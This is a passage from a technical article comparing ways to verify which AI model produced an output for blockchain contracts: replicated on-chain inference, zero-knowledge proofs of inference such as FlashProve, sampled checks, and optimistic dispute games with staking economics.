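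The discussion also led Aerni and colleagues to correct their report that matrix multiplication took up 98.7 percent of the cost of producing a token, a figure from a single small model. They measured five more set-ups and found 95.6 to 98.5 percent for transformers, the usual design for language models, but only 75 percent for Mamba, which has a different design. Speeding up multiplication would therefore help Mamba less.

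Another way to lower α is to choose weights that are easier to multiply. Aerni and colleagues wrote special code for "ternary" models, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 (times a shared scale), and got α down to about 1.00. They ran ternary models with 560 million and 3.9 billion parameters, for which the formula gives about 36 and 5 tokens per call at that α. They also proved that skipping individual zero weights does not help with the integer code they measured, because checking for zeros costs more than skipping them saves.

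### Long answers, time and money

Even 28 tokens is only about 21 words, so most answers take several calls. In the first call, the contract reads the prompt and starts generating the answer. Before the budget runs out, it stops and saves its state, including the model's intermediate results for the text so far. The next call loads this state and continues. The user's software keeps making calls until the answer is complete.

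Saving and loading the state uses part of the budget. Aerni and colleagues found that this part grows in proportion to the state's size, so developers can plan for it. The researchers ran a ten-turn chat this way on a 13-node subnet.

The network's target speed is 2 billion instructions per second on each thread, and a contract can use only one thread for such calls, so a full call takes at least 20 seconds. At 28 tokens per call, a 100-token answer from the 0.5-billion-parameter model needs about 143 billion instructions. That takes about 71 seconds, plus the time for the prompt and the saved state. In *Llama.cpp on the Internet Computer*, the maintainer described an early demonstration with the slower software in which one answer took about two minutes.

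According to the Internet Computer's *Cycle costs* page, a billion instructions cost about 0.137 cents on a 13-node subnet. A full call costs about 5.5 cents. At 28 tokens per call, that is about 0.2 cents per token, or almost $2,000 per million tokens. Fees rise in proportion to the number of nodes, so the same call costs about 14 cents on the 34-node subnet that the Internet Computer recommends for financial contracts.

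The table compares the maintainer's measurements on the older software with the formula's results for α = 1.53. The costs are for a 13-node subnet and leave out the prompt and the saved state.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per call, older software | Tokens per call, formula | Cost of 100 tokens, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 40 | 97 | $0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 12–14 | 26 | $0.21 |
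| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 4 | 10.5 | $0.52 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled | 1.78 billion | 2–3 | 7.3 | $0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | no measurement | 1.6 | $3.35 |

In an older forum post, *What Makes AI on Blockchain Hard?*, DFINITY estimated that a Llama model with about 7 billion parameters would need tens of billions of operations to answer a prompt, which would take tens of seconds to minutes. The newer measurements suggest that this estimate was too low. By the formula, an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 24 billion instructions per token, so a 100-token answer would take about 20 minutes.

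Some tasks suit the budget better than generating text. For example, a contract that searches documents can use a model to turn each text into a list of numbers. It can process many tokens together, so it loads each weight only once for the whole batch. Aerni and colleagues processed about 126 input tokens per call with a 300-million-parameter model of this kind.

### Memory

Aerni and colleagues found that as models get larger, they exceed a contract's memory limit before its instruction budget. A contract has 4 GiB of working memory, or 6 GiB if the developer compiles it for 64-bit addresses. (A GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes.) An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 7.5 GiB at one byte per weight, which exceeds both limits. At half a byte per weight it takes about 3.7 GiB, so the weights alone would fit in the larger memory.

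The Internet Computer also limits how much memory a call can access. Each contract has up to 500 GiB of slower, permanent storage, but one call can read only 2 GiB of it. This storage is poorly suited to a large model's weights because the model needs nearly all of them for each token. Ternary models ease the problem by using about two bits per weight, so the weights of the 3.9-billion-parameter model fill less than 1 GiB.

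Developers do use the models that fit. The maintainer reported that the application funnAI had been running the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model inside contracts without trouble. Another developer in the thread had two models of about that size in production, but found that anything much larger exceeded the instruction limit.

### One million parameters on Solana

Solana is a ledger designed for fast, cheap transactions, and it limits each one to a small amount of computation. A developer who goes by STACCoverflow wrote a Solana program that runs TinyStories-1M, a language model that writes simple children's stories. The model has one million parameters, 1/500 as many as the small Qwen model.

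STACCoverflow, in *solana-llm*, reports that each token takes about 191 transactions and 148.5 million compute units, Solana's measure of work. One transaction can use at most 1.4 million units, so a token would need more than 100 transactions even if each one were full. The actual number is higher because the work does not divide evenly into full transactions. The program cuts each of the model's eight layers into 15 steps, such as a quarter of one large multiplication, and stores the results on the ledger between steps. The developer estimates that writing one sentence takes a quarter of Solana's capacity for a minute.

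Each token costs about 0.001 SOL, Solana's currency, and storing the model ties up about 78.65 SOL. If one SOL were worth $100, each token would cost 10 cents and storage would tie up $7,865. These figures deserve less weight than those from the Internet Computer, because STACCoverflow admits to having "no idea if this actually works on mainnet" (the live network) and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement.

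The program includes a game in which a player pays 1 SOL, chooses a prompt, and wins the whole pot if the model writes the word "magic". If the program always picks the most likely token, a player could run the tiny public model at home, search for a prompt that produces the word, and pay to enter only after finding one. The replicated run on the blockchain would then produce the same output, and the contract would pay out.

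### What replication guarantees

Aerni and colleagues directly compared the text their ternary models produced on different machines on the Internet Computer. The outputs were identical, byte for byte, on a local test machine, a 13-node subnet in the live network and another standard subnet. The outputs still matched when the researchers rebuilt the software or converted the weights separately.

The nodes can agree because they run the model on ordinary processors, with one thread per contract, so they always add numbers in the same order. Graphics processors are faster but often round differently from one another. If a contract needs randomness to choose among likely tokens, the network gives every node the same random number.

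As long as fewer than a third of the Internet Computer's nodes misbehave, users can rely on the result being what the contract's code produces from its weights and the input. An operator can't secretly swap in a cheaper model or enter "approve" by hand. However, whoever controls the contract can still openly replace its code, unless they have given up that power, and the nodes will then run the new version.

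Replication doesn't improve the answer either, and the budget pushes developers towards weak models. Aerni and colleagues call quality "today the binding constraint" when choosing a model. A lender could run a small credit-scoring model this way at little cost, but a model that can reliably detect a forged payslip or a hidden instruction in an application would probably be far too large.

### Is the Llama service on-chain?

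The Internet Computer seems to offer a way around this limit. Contracts can send prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, through a shared contract called the LLM canister. An earlier documentation page, *Onchain AI*, described inference as running on "nodes running model weights onchain" with "no off-chain dependencies". The current version, *AI inference*, is worded a little more cautiously, with weights "on the network" and "no external dependencies", but a table on the same page still lists the location of inference as "Onchain (ICP nodes)".

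DFINITY's launch post, *Introducing the LLM Canister*, describes running the model outside the contract. The canister only queues prompts, and separate machines called "AI workers" collect them, run the model and send back the answers. The DFINITY team managed these workers, and a DFINITY developer said in the discussion that the first version passed the prompts to an external provider. The team planned to run the model on its own workers and later hand them over to independent operators. According to the post, DFINITY chose this design because it expected contracts to handle only models of around one billion parameters, even with better software.

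Later evidence still suggests that the service uses off-chain workers. The README in DFINITY's code repository, *LLMs on the IC* (2025), repeats the description of workers and a queue. When a user later described a design with an off-chain worker, a DFINITY employee confirmed in the launch thread that the service worked that way and warned that such a worker was a single point of failure. In 2026 the maintainer of the on-chain llama.cpp contract also said the service was "indeed off chain" but did not know where the model was running.

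The instruction budget supports the same conclusion. The service is currently free and allows answers of up to 1,000 tokens. A contract on a 13-node subnet would need more than 600 full calls, over three hours and about 33 dollars in fees to produce an answer of that length. DFINITY also once announced support for Qwen3 32B, but by the formula, a model of that size could not finish one token within a call. Running large models on graphics processors under consensus might change this, but the Internet Computer's *Run AI models as real smart contracts* listed that as a long-term goal.

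As far as the public evidence shows, the launch post is still right that the prompt and the answer pass through the ledger but the inference happens elsewhere. The term "ICP nodes" is accurate only if it includes the workers, which do not check one another's computations the way a subnet's nodes do. It is less clear who operates the workers now. In the launch thread, one user wrote that for the moment people could only trust the providers not to keep their prompts. The reply asked who the providers were and suggested that the ledger should identify them.

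The current documentation also describes the answers as deterministic and "verifiable by the subnet", because the random seed comes from the network. A known seed would help someone repeat the inference, but the subnet's nodes do not repeat it. At launch, the developer said the GPU software he had tried could give different results even with the same seed. The LLM canister's code was also not public when DFINITY wrote the README.

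If our lender used this service, all 13 nodes would agree that the reply was "approve", but none could verify that Llama had generated it. The lender would have to trust the worker's operator or ask for a proof that the nodes could check without running the model.

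## Measurements: proving mathematically which model produced an output

The lender could ask for a zero-knowledge proof of inference (zkML). Until 2025, these proofs were so slow to make that researchers mostly worked with small models, but a prototype from November 2026 can make them for a model with 400 billion weights.

### What the operator proves

Call the model's weights θ, its input x and its output y. The model's architecture, f, is the public recipe of calculations that turns weights and an input into an output. Before the run, the operator publishes commitments to θ and x. The proof then establishes this statement:

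*The operator knows weights θ and an input x that match the commitments, and y = f(θ, x).*

A useful proof system must be complete, meaning an honest operator can always make a proof that passes, and sound, meaning nobody with realistic computing power can make a passing proof of a false statement. If it is also zero-knowledge, the proof reveals nothing about θ or x beyond the statement itself. Allen and colleagues note that people in the blockchain industry often use "ZK" for any short, quickly checked proof, even one that hides nothing. A lender that wants to keep its weights secret should therefore check whether a system sold as "ZK" hides them.

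Zero knowledge hides the data only from whoever checks the proof. In the loan example, the operator still sees the applicant's salary because it needs that figure to run the model. Hiding the application from the operator too would require computing on encrypted data, which makes inference much slower. Since the answers are public, someone who submitted many applications could still learn a good deal about how the model decides.

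### From fractions to whole numbers

Most proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. A model's weights are fractions, so the operator first has to scale and round them to whole numbers, a step called quantisation.

Suppose a weight is 0.37, an input is 1.25 and the scale is 100. The operator multiplies 37 by 125 and gets 4,625, which stands for 0.4625 at a scale of 10,000. To return to a scale of 100, it divides by 100 and rounds down to 46. It also has to prove that it rounded correctly, by showing that 4,625 = 46 × 100 + 25 and that the remainder, 25, lies between 0 and 99.

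All this rounding changes the model slightly. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) measured the change by giving the same three-token sequences to different versions of a model and adding up the differences between the scores that each version assigned to every possible next token. Identical copies differed by up to about 11 because graphics processors round differently from run to run. Converting the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to 8-bit numbers produced a difference of at least 3,499. Spread over roughly 385,000 scores, that is about 0.01 per score, so the two versions would usually pick the same token but would sometimes diverge over a long answer.

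The operator therefore has to give customers the quantised model's answers, because a proof of the quantised model might not match an answer from the original. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its conversion caused no significant loss of accuracy, while *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still counts lost precision among the main difficulties of proving language models.

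Quantisation can also leave an honest operator unable to prove a correct run. If a developer chooses the scales from sample inputs, an unusual application could produce a number outside the expected range, and the operator would have no valid proof. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing the scales from the weights alone, so that they work for every input.

### Checking a product cheaply

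Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's work, and there is a cheap way to check it. Take these two matrices:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the operator claims that it is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The checker multiplies both sides of the claim by the vector v = (1, 1):

- Cv = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)
- Bv = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), so A(Bv) = (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93)

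If C were correct, the two results would be equal, so the mismatch between 94 and 93 shows that C is wrong. The checker found this without multiplying A by B. The check saves little work on matrices this small, but for two matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns each, it takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for the ordinary method.

An operator who knew v in advance could pass the test by also changing 43 to 42, which makes the second row add up to 93 again. The checker therefore chooses v at random after the operator has committed to C. If each entry of v can take a billion values, a wrong product has at most a one in a billion chance of passing. Rūsiņš Freivalds introduced this method in the 1970s.

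A contract cannot use this check directly, because the checker has to read all three matrices. One of them holds the model's weights, which are too large for the ledger and may be secret. The sum-check protocol avoids this problem by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about a few numbers.

The disputed entry is a sum of two products, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. Draw one straight line through 3 and 4, and another through 6 and 8:

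a(t) = 3 + t and b(t) = 6 + 2t

At t = 0 the lines give the first pair of numbers, and at t = 1 they give the second. Their product is g(t) = 18 + 12t + 2t², and g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. An honest operator sends the checker this polynomial. An operator who claims 51 has to send a different one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, such as 18 + 13t + 2t².

The checker now picks a random t, say 5. The false polynomial gives 133, but a(5) × b(5) = 8 × 16 = 128, so the operator gets caught. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two values of t, so with a billion possible values, a false claim survives with a probability of at most two in a billion. The checker needs only the numbers a(5) and b(5), and the operator can prove that they follow from the committed data without revealing the rest. (Zero-knowledge versions also mask these numbers.)

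Longer sums take several rounds, each of which halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. In each round, the operator sends a small polynomial, and the checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim. The polynomial's value at a random point then becomes the claim for the next round.

A neural network is a stack of such calculations. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, starts with a claim about the network's output and uses sum-check to turn it into a claim about the previous layer, repeating this until it reaches the input. According to *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*, the protocol suits neural networks because they have many layers and process many tokens in parallel. Older methods often needed a commitment to every intermediate result, which took a lot of computation.

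So far the operator and the checker have exchanged messages, but a contract has to check the proof from a single message. Under the Fiat–Shamir method, the operator replaces each of the checker's random challenges with a hash of everything it has sent up to that point. It cannot pick a convenient challenge, because any change to its messages changes the hash.

### Steps that are not multiplication

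A language model also uses functions that a few additions and multiplications cannot express, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities. The developers prepare a table of inputs and outputs for these functions, and the operator proves that every pair it used appears in the table. The operator can prove rounding the same way, using a table of the allowed remainders.

A table for an 8-bit input needs 256 rows, one for a 16-bit input needs 65,536, and one for a 32-bit input needs over four billion. Some functions can be computed with smaller tables. For example, because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, the operator can split a 16-bit exponent into two halves, look up each one in a table of 256 rows and multiply the results.

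Yang and colleagues build a separate proof method for each basic operation, so developers can assemble a proof for a new model from existing parts.

### Proving a whole answer

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, so proving the tokens separately would repeat a lot of work. Instead, once the answer is complete, the operator can run the whole text through the model in a single pass. Each prediction depends only on the text before it, so this pass gives the model's prediction at every position. The operator then proves that each token in the answer matches the prediction for its position.

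Wang and colleagues use this approach for the full record of an agent's work, including its tool calls. If the software picks tokens partly at random, the proof must also cover the random seed and how each token was picked. Otherwise, the operator could choose any token the model gave a nonzero probability and claim it was drawn at random.

### How fast it has become

In August 2025, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported producing proofs for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, 185 and 279 times faster than two earlier systems. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial proof of concept for a single token, and their own system, DeepProve, covers all the tokens of an answer. The table shows how speeds have changed since.

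| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | 2.9; 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s | Up to 31 tokens per second if several machines share the work |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 2.5 | 0.42 s | Transcript of 512 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 | 0.16 to 0.65 s | One H100 processor; one sequence of 16,000 tokens; 8-bit multiplications |
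| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 111 | 17 to 21 s | One H100 processor; 24 requests of 1,024 tokens; 4-bit weights |

Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token, which they say is 767 times faster than zkGPT. That ratio would put zkGPT at about 307 seconds per token, far above the 25 seconds that Qu and colleagues measured, probably because zkGPT has to cover the whole preceding text again for each new token, which adds a lot of work over 512 tokens. The comparison reflects the advantage of proving the transcript in one pass more than the speed of either system on a short text.

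Three mathematicians founded the Israeli start-up Attestable in 2025. According to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, the company wants to help companies and governments verify what happens inside AI systems. In its August 2026 launch post, it wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs were "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* compares this claim with the company's technical post, which calls the measurements "alpha results" and lists limits. The prover handled at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of Gemma 4's context window, and used whole numbers for the matrix multiplications and floating-point numbers for the other steps.

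At 53 tokens per second, a full sequence would take about five minutes. That speed is impressive for a model of this size. But as of August 12, noze had found no code that outsiders could run and no name for the proof system, so nobody outside the company could examine its claim of 100-bit security.

FlashProve is newer and easier to examine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it on November 2 as joint work with researchers at EPFL, MIT and other institutions. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of processor time for the same number of tokens, although the two teams may have used different hardware.

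Part of the speed comes from the choice of model. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, about 17 billion out of 400 billion. FlashProve's work is proportional to those 17 billion. It also moves the weights through the graphics processor one layer at a time, so one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough, as long as the machine has about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

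The rest comes from proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists the speeds for different batch sizes. With 24 requests, the prover handles 111 tokens per second but takes about 221 seconds to finish. With a single request, it handles only 17 tokens per second and finishes in about a minute. Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. That might cover a short loan form, but not one with bank statements attached.

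Proving an answer also takes much more computation than producing it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving took about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model, and about 94 times as much when the ordinary system was at its busiest. The comparison is a little uneven, because the ordinary system used 8-bit numbers on eight processors and the prover used 4-bit weights on one. Even so, both figures are far lower than the estimate by Pal and colleagues, who in February described such proofs as thousands of times slower than inference.

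If a machine with one H100 rents for $3 an hour, proving a million tokens costs about $7.60. Running a model with 0.5 billion parameters inside a contract on the Internet Computer costs almost $2,000 per million tokens, so proving a much larger model's output off-chain is far cheaper than replicating a small model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's report on a workshop in May, called real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. FlashProve already has the throughput for real-time use, but its users still have to wait for the proof.

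### Getting the proof into a contract

The on-chain fee for a proof depends on the proof's size and the work of checking it, not on proving time. The size determines how much data the ledger has to carry, and every node repeats the check. Proving time determines how long the applicant waits and how much the operator spends on hardware.

FlashProve's proof for one request is 18.78 megabytes. Ethereum charges 40 gas for nearly every byte of a transaction that consists mostly of data, so submitting the data alone would use about 750 million gas. That would fill more than 12 blocks at the current limit of 60 million gas per block. Attestable's smallest proof, at 4.35 mebibytes, would still fill three. Checking FlashProve's proof also takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, which is longer than the 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks.

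The operator can deal with both problems by checking the large proof off-chain and then producing a second proof that the check ran correctly and the large proof passed. Checking takes much less work than inference, so the second proof can be smaller, and the operator can repeat the step until the proof is small enough. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of the DeepSeek model whose final proof is the same size however long the calculation was. Lagrange, the company behind DeepProve, combines proofs in a similar way. Several machines each prove one part of an inference, and the system merges their proofs into one compact proof.

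Many blockchain projects use a system called Groth16 for the last step. Its proofs are about 256 bytes, and an Ethereum contract can check one for roughly 200,000 to 250,000 gas, whatever the size of the model. At the gas prices that Alhaidari and colleagues assumed for their fraud detectors, that is about 80 cents. A lender could easily afford this for a 1,000-dollar loan, but few people would pay it for each reply from a chatbot. An operator can lower the fee to about a cent per answer by covering 100 answers with one proof.

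Compression takes extra time, which FlashProve's published speeds do not include. It can also weaken the guarantee. FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers. Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. An attacker who can forge the small proof does not need to forge the large one. Groth16 also needs a trusted setup, in which a group generates secret random numbers and then destroys them. If every member kept their share, together they could forge proofs. The DeepSeek design avoids such a setup. Razzaq notes that Starknet, a network that settles on Ethereum, is built on the same type of proof as FlashProve, so developers have some experience making such proofs small enough for contracts.

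### Cheaper checks that can miss things

A full proof covers every step of the model's run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a random sample of the steps, which cuts the operator's extra work from minutes to milliseconds.

The operator saves all the intermediate values of a run and commits to them with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that lets the operator later prove that any single value it reveals was in the original set. The checker picks a few random paths through the network, from the output back to the input. The operator reveals the values along those paths, and the checker tests whether they fit the model.

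This works well against an operator who has swapped in another model, because different models tend to produce different values almost everywhere. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this for an image classifier and for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They also tried to fake the intermediate values in several ways, such as using gradient descent to search for values that would pass, but every attempt was detected. These tests provide little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried, whereas the soundness proof for a full zero-knowledge system covers every attack within its assumptions.

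Small changes are harder to catch. If an operator's tampering affects one path in 1,000, a checker who samples 100 paths has about a 10 percent chance of noticing. Over 50 such runs, the chance of catching it at least once rises to over 99 percent. The method is therefore better for auditing a service that answers thousands of questions than for checking a single decision about 50,000 dollars.

A stake can make up for some of the missed cases. If cheating brings in 1,000 dollars and the checker catches it 10 percent of the time, cheating loses money on average only if the operator stands to lose more than 9,000 dollars when caught.

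When the checker tests only a sample, its random choices also have to come from a source the operator doesn't control. With a full proof, the operator can safely derive the challenges by hashing its own messages, because even trillions of attempts would almost certainly not produce a challenge that a false proof could pass. But if a sample has a 90 percent chance of missing the tampering, the operator could make harmless changes to its data and hash again until one did, usually on the first or second try. A contract could instead take its random numbers from a block that appears after the operator's commitment.

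Pal and colleagues, some of whom work at the blockchain company Ritual, developed a statistical check for customers who already use encrypted inference. The customer hides three extra "sentinel" tokens at random positions in her prompt and arranges the model's attention so that they do not affect the answer. The operator runs the model but cannot see which tokens are sentinels. The customer then compares the model's scores for the sentinels with scores a trusted party computed in advance.

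The scores were very distinctive. Honest runs differed from the stored scores by at most about 11, but even one step of further training changed the scores by at least 471. Pal and colleagues therefore suggest accepting differences of up to 15 or 20. For a 100-token prompt, the chance of guessing all three positions is about one in 177,000.

But an operator that leaves out one token at random will miss all three sentinels 97 percent of the time. This would save almost no computing, but it might change the meaning of the customer's question by dropping the word "not". The method also requires public weights, and it fits a ledger poorly because the sentinels' positions have to stay secret and a contract can't keep them secret. One version was about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge system from 2024, but FlashProve may since have removed much of that advantage.

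### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof does not show that the model is any good, so researchers have also tried to prove facts about the model itself. For instance, a lender could prove, without revealing the model's weights, that changing only an applicant's sex would never change the decision.

Such certificates can be wrong even when the proof is valid. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) shows that earlier systems had this problem because they used a method designed for exact numbers, then rounded the numbers to fit the proof. If the true difference between two scores is 0.004 and the system keeps two decimal places, it may certify that there is no difference. Azkaban instead keeps a lower and an upper bound for each value, so that the exact result always lies between them. It is up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system for certifying fairness and handles much larger networks,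 although these are still simpler types than language models.

The proof would also pass if the applicant had forged her payslip. Wang and colleagues can at least extend a proof to an agent's tools, to show that data came from a particular website or that a program produced a result. In their test on a coding assistant, the complete proof took about 100 seconds to make and 0.28 seconds to check. The operator could no longer invent a bank's reply, but users would still have to trust the bank's website, as they do with any oracle's source.

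An operator can also cheat with a valid proof by choosing which run to submit. Suppose the model approves a weak application 5 percent of the time, depending on the random seed. An operator who tries 50 seeds has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one approval, and can then submit a valid proof of that run. To prevent this, the contract should supply the seed and accept only one result per application. It also needs a rule for operators who submit nothing when they dislike the answer.

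Finally, the checking program can contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They wrote one checker in Lean and a faster one in C++, and both gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand. The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it cannot make a sound checker accept a false answer, but it could leak the weights that the proof is supposed to hide.

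## Measurements: accepting an output unless someone challenges it

An operator has to produce a zero-knowledge proof even if nobody doubts the answer, whereas optimistic verification requires extra work only when somebody objects. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applied the optimistic approach to AI models, borrowing it from "rollups", networks that process transactions away from Ethereum and post the results there.

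In the loan example, the operator locks up a stake, then runs the model off-chain and posts the answer, "approve". For a fixed period, called the challenge window, anyone who also locks up a stake can rerun the model and dispute the answer. If nobody disputes it before the window closes, the contract pays the applicant. If there is a dispute, the contract has to settle it without running the model.

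### Finding the wrong step

Both sides start from the same input. If their answers differ, there must be a step where they agreed beforehand and disagreed afterwards. They can find it by repeatedly cutting the calculation in half. Suppose the calculation adds up eight numbers:

| Step | Number added | Operator's total | Challenger's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
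| 4 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 6 | 31 | 30 |
| 7 | 2 | 33 | 32 |
| 8 | 5 | 38 | 37 |

1. After step 4, both sides have 21, so the error lies in steps 5 to 8.
2. After step 6, the operator has 31 and the challenger has 30, so the error lies in step 5 or 6.
3. After step 5, both have 24, so the error is in step 6.

The contract adds 24 and 6, gets 30, and slashes the operator's stake, having done one addition instead of eight. A dispute over a calculation with n steps takes log₂ n rounds, so a trillion steps take about forty, since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion.

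In opML, each step is one instruction on a simple virtual processor with up to 4 gigabytes of memory. The parties post only the root of a Merkle tree that covers the memory in 32-byte pieces. At the end of the dispute, they give the contract the few pieces that the disputed instruction uses and the hashes that link those pieces to the root. Anyone who misses a deadline loses the dispute.

### Disputes that follow the network's structure

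A virtual processor of this kind executes one instruction at a time and can't use a graphics processor. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Agatha* that these limits slowed neural networks by a factor of 620 on average in earlier dispute systems.

Their alternative treats a network as a graph of large operations, such as matrix multiplications. The image classifier ResNet50 has 387 of these operations, which contain about 8 billion basic steps. The parties first compare the outputs of whole operations, which they can compute at full speed with ordinary software. After finding the disputed operation, they break it into basic steps, and the contract carries out a single addition or multiplication.

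Agatha also divides the calculation into 32 parts per round instead of two. A dispute over a trillion steps then takes eight rounds, though each round involves more hashes.

Conway and colleagues adopted the same two phases for opML. They report that it can run a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, about 26 gigabytes in size, on an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. During a dispute, the virtual processor loads only the pieces of the model it needs. They do not report how long such a dispute takes.

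Agatha's graph has to be fixed in advance, which suits an image classifier. A language model runs its graph again for every token and stops when it produces an end marker, so the number of steps depends on the output. That is one reason Conway and colleagues kept a general-purpose processor for the last phase. Mirkin, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed Arbigraph, which extends dispute games to general programs with loops and branches. They want to let smart contracts use machine learning to interpret complicated situations.

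### How large the stake has to be

Let G be the operator's gain from a false result, S its stake, and p the probability that somebody catches the error. The operator gains G with probability 1 − p and loses S with probability p. Cheating therefore loses money on average if

p × S > (1 − p) × G

If the gain is 100 dollars and the detection rate p is 5 percent, the stake has to exceed 0.95 × 100 / 0.05 = 1,900 dollars. If p is 50 percent, the stake only has to exceed 100 dollars.

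The gain from cheating depends on what the output is used for. An operator that secretly uses a cheaper model may save only a cent per answer, and a stake of 20 cents would be enough to deter that. But an operator that approves a 1,000-dollar loan for an accomplice could gain the full amount, and deterring it at the same detection rate would take a stake of more than 19,000 dollars.

A stake large enough for one result may be too small for many. Suppose the operator posts 50 false results at once, each worth 100 dollars, and the contract blocks only the ones that somebody catches. The operator has a 92 percent chance of losing its 1,900-dollar stake, but it can expect to collect 4,750 dollars from the results nobody catches, for an expected profit of about 3,000 dollars. The contract should require a separate stake for each pending result.

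It should also destroy part of any stake it confiscates. If the successful challenger received everything, a cheating operator that saw a challenge coming could challenge itself first from a second account and get its money back.

### Why checkers might stop checking

Suppose rerunning the model costs $1 and catching a false result earns $200. Checking then pays only if the operator cheats more than once in 200 answers. If the stake keeps the operator honest, checkers lose $1 on every check. They then have good reason to stop, which makes cheating safe again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

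Conway and colleagues analyse it as a game between one operator and one checker. Let C be the cost of checking, R the reward for catching an error, and L the checker's loss from an uncaught error. In equilibrium, the operator cheats with probability C / (R + L), which is 0.5 percent in the example if L is zero. A larger reward lowers this rate but never brings it to zero.

Their remedy is an "attention challenge". The operator first posts only a hash of its answer. Each checker combines the answer with her own account address and hashes the result. If the hash falls below a threshold, she has to respond on-chain or pay a penalty. She can't tell whether she has to respond without knowing the answer, so checking is worthwhile if the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of checking.

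In the paper's example, inference costs 0.1 cents, the chance of being called is one in 1,000, and the penalty is 1 dollar. The scheme adds about 0.2 cents per request. With these numbers, skipping the inference saves 0.1 cents and carries an expected penalty of 0.1 cents, so the penalty would have to be a little higher to deter it.

The scheme also needs an answer that is hard to guess. In the loan example, a checker could skip running the model, hash "approve" and "refuse", and see which matches the operator's hash. The contract would have to require something that only a full run produces, such as a hash of the model's intermediate values. Even then, one checker could do the work and pass the result to the others.

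*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds random audits, which users pay for through their fees. The audits guarantee a minimum detection rate even if every volunteer stops challenging results. If audits and voluntary challenges together cover 5 percent of results, and miss one in 1,000 of the false results they examine, the detection rate is 4.995 percent.

### When honest machines disagree

A dispute game can identify a cheat only if honest runs give the same result. Floating-point rounding breaks this condition because the order of operations can change the result, sometimes by a lot. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 is rounded away. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1.

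Zheng and colleagues traced such differences to several causes. Some processors add four numbers at a time and others eight. Some software libraries use fast approximations by default, and some programs replace a division with a multiplication by the reciprocal. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. An honest operator could then lose its stake to an honest challenger who uses a different graphics card.

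One remedy is to use whole numbers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order in which they're added. opML and Agatha round values so that much of the model's arithmetic uses whole numbers, similar to zero-knowledge systems. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this might reduce accuracy by about 1 percent, or by 0.1 percent if developers round only the operations that need the most computation.

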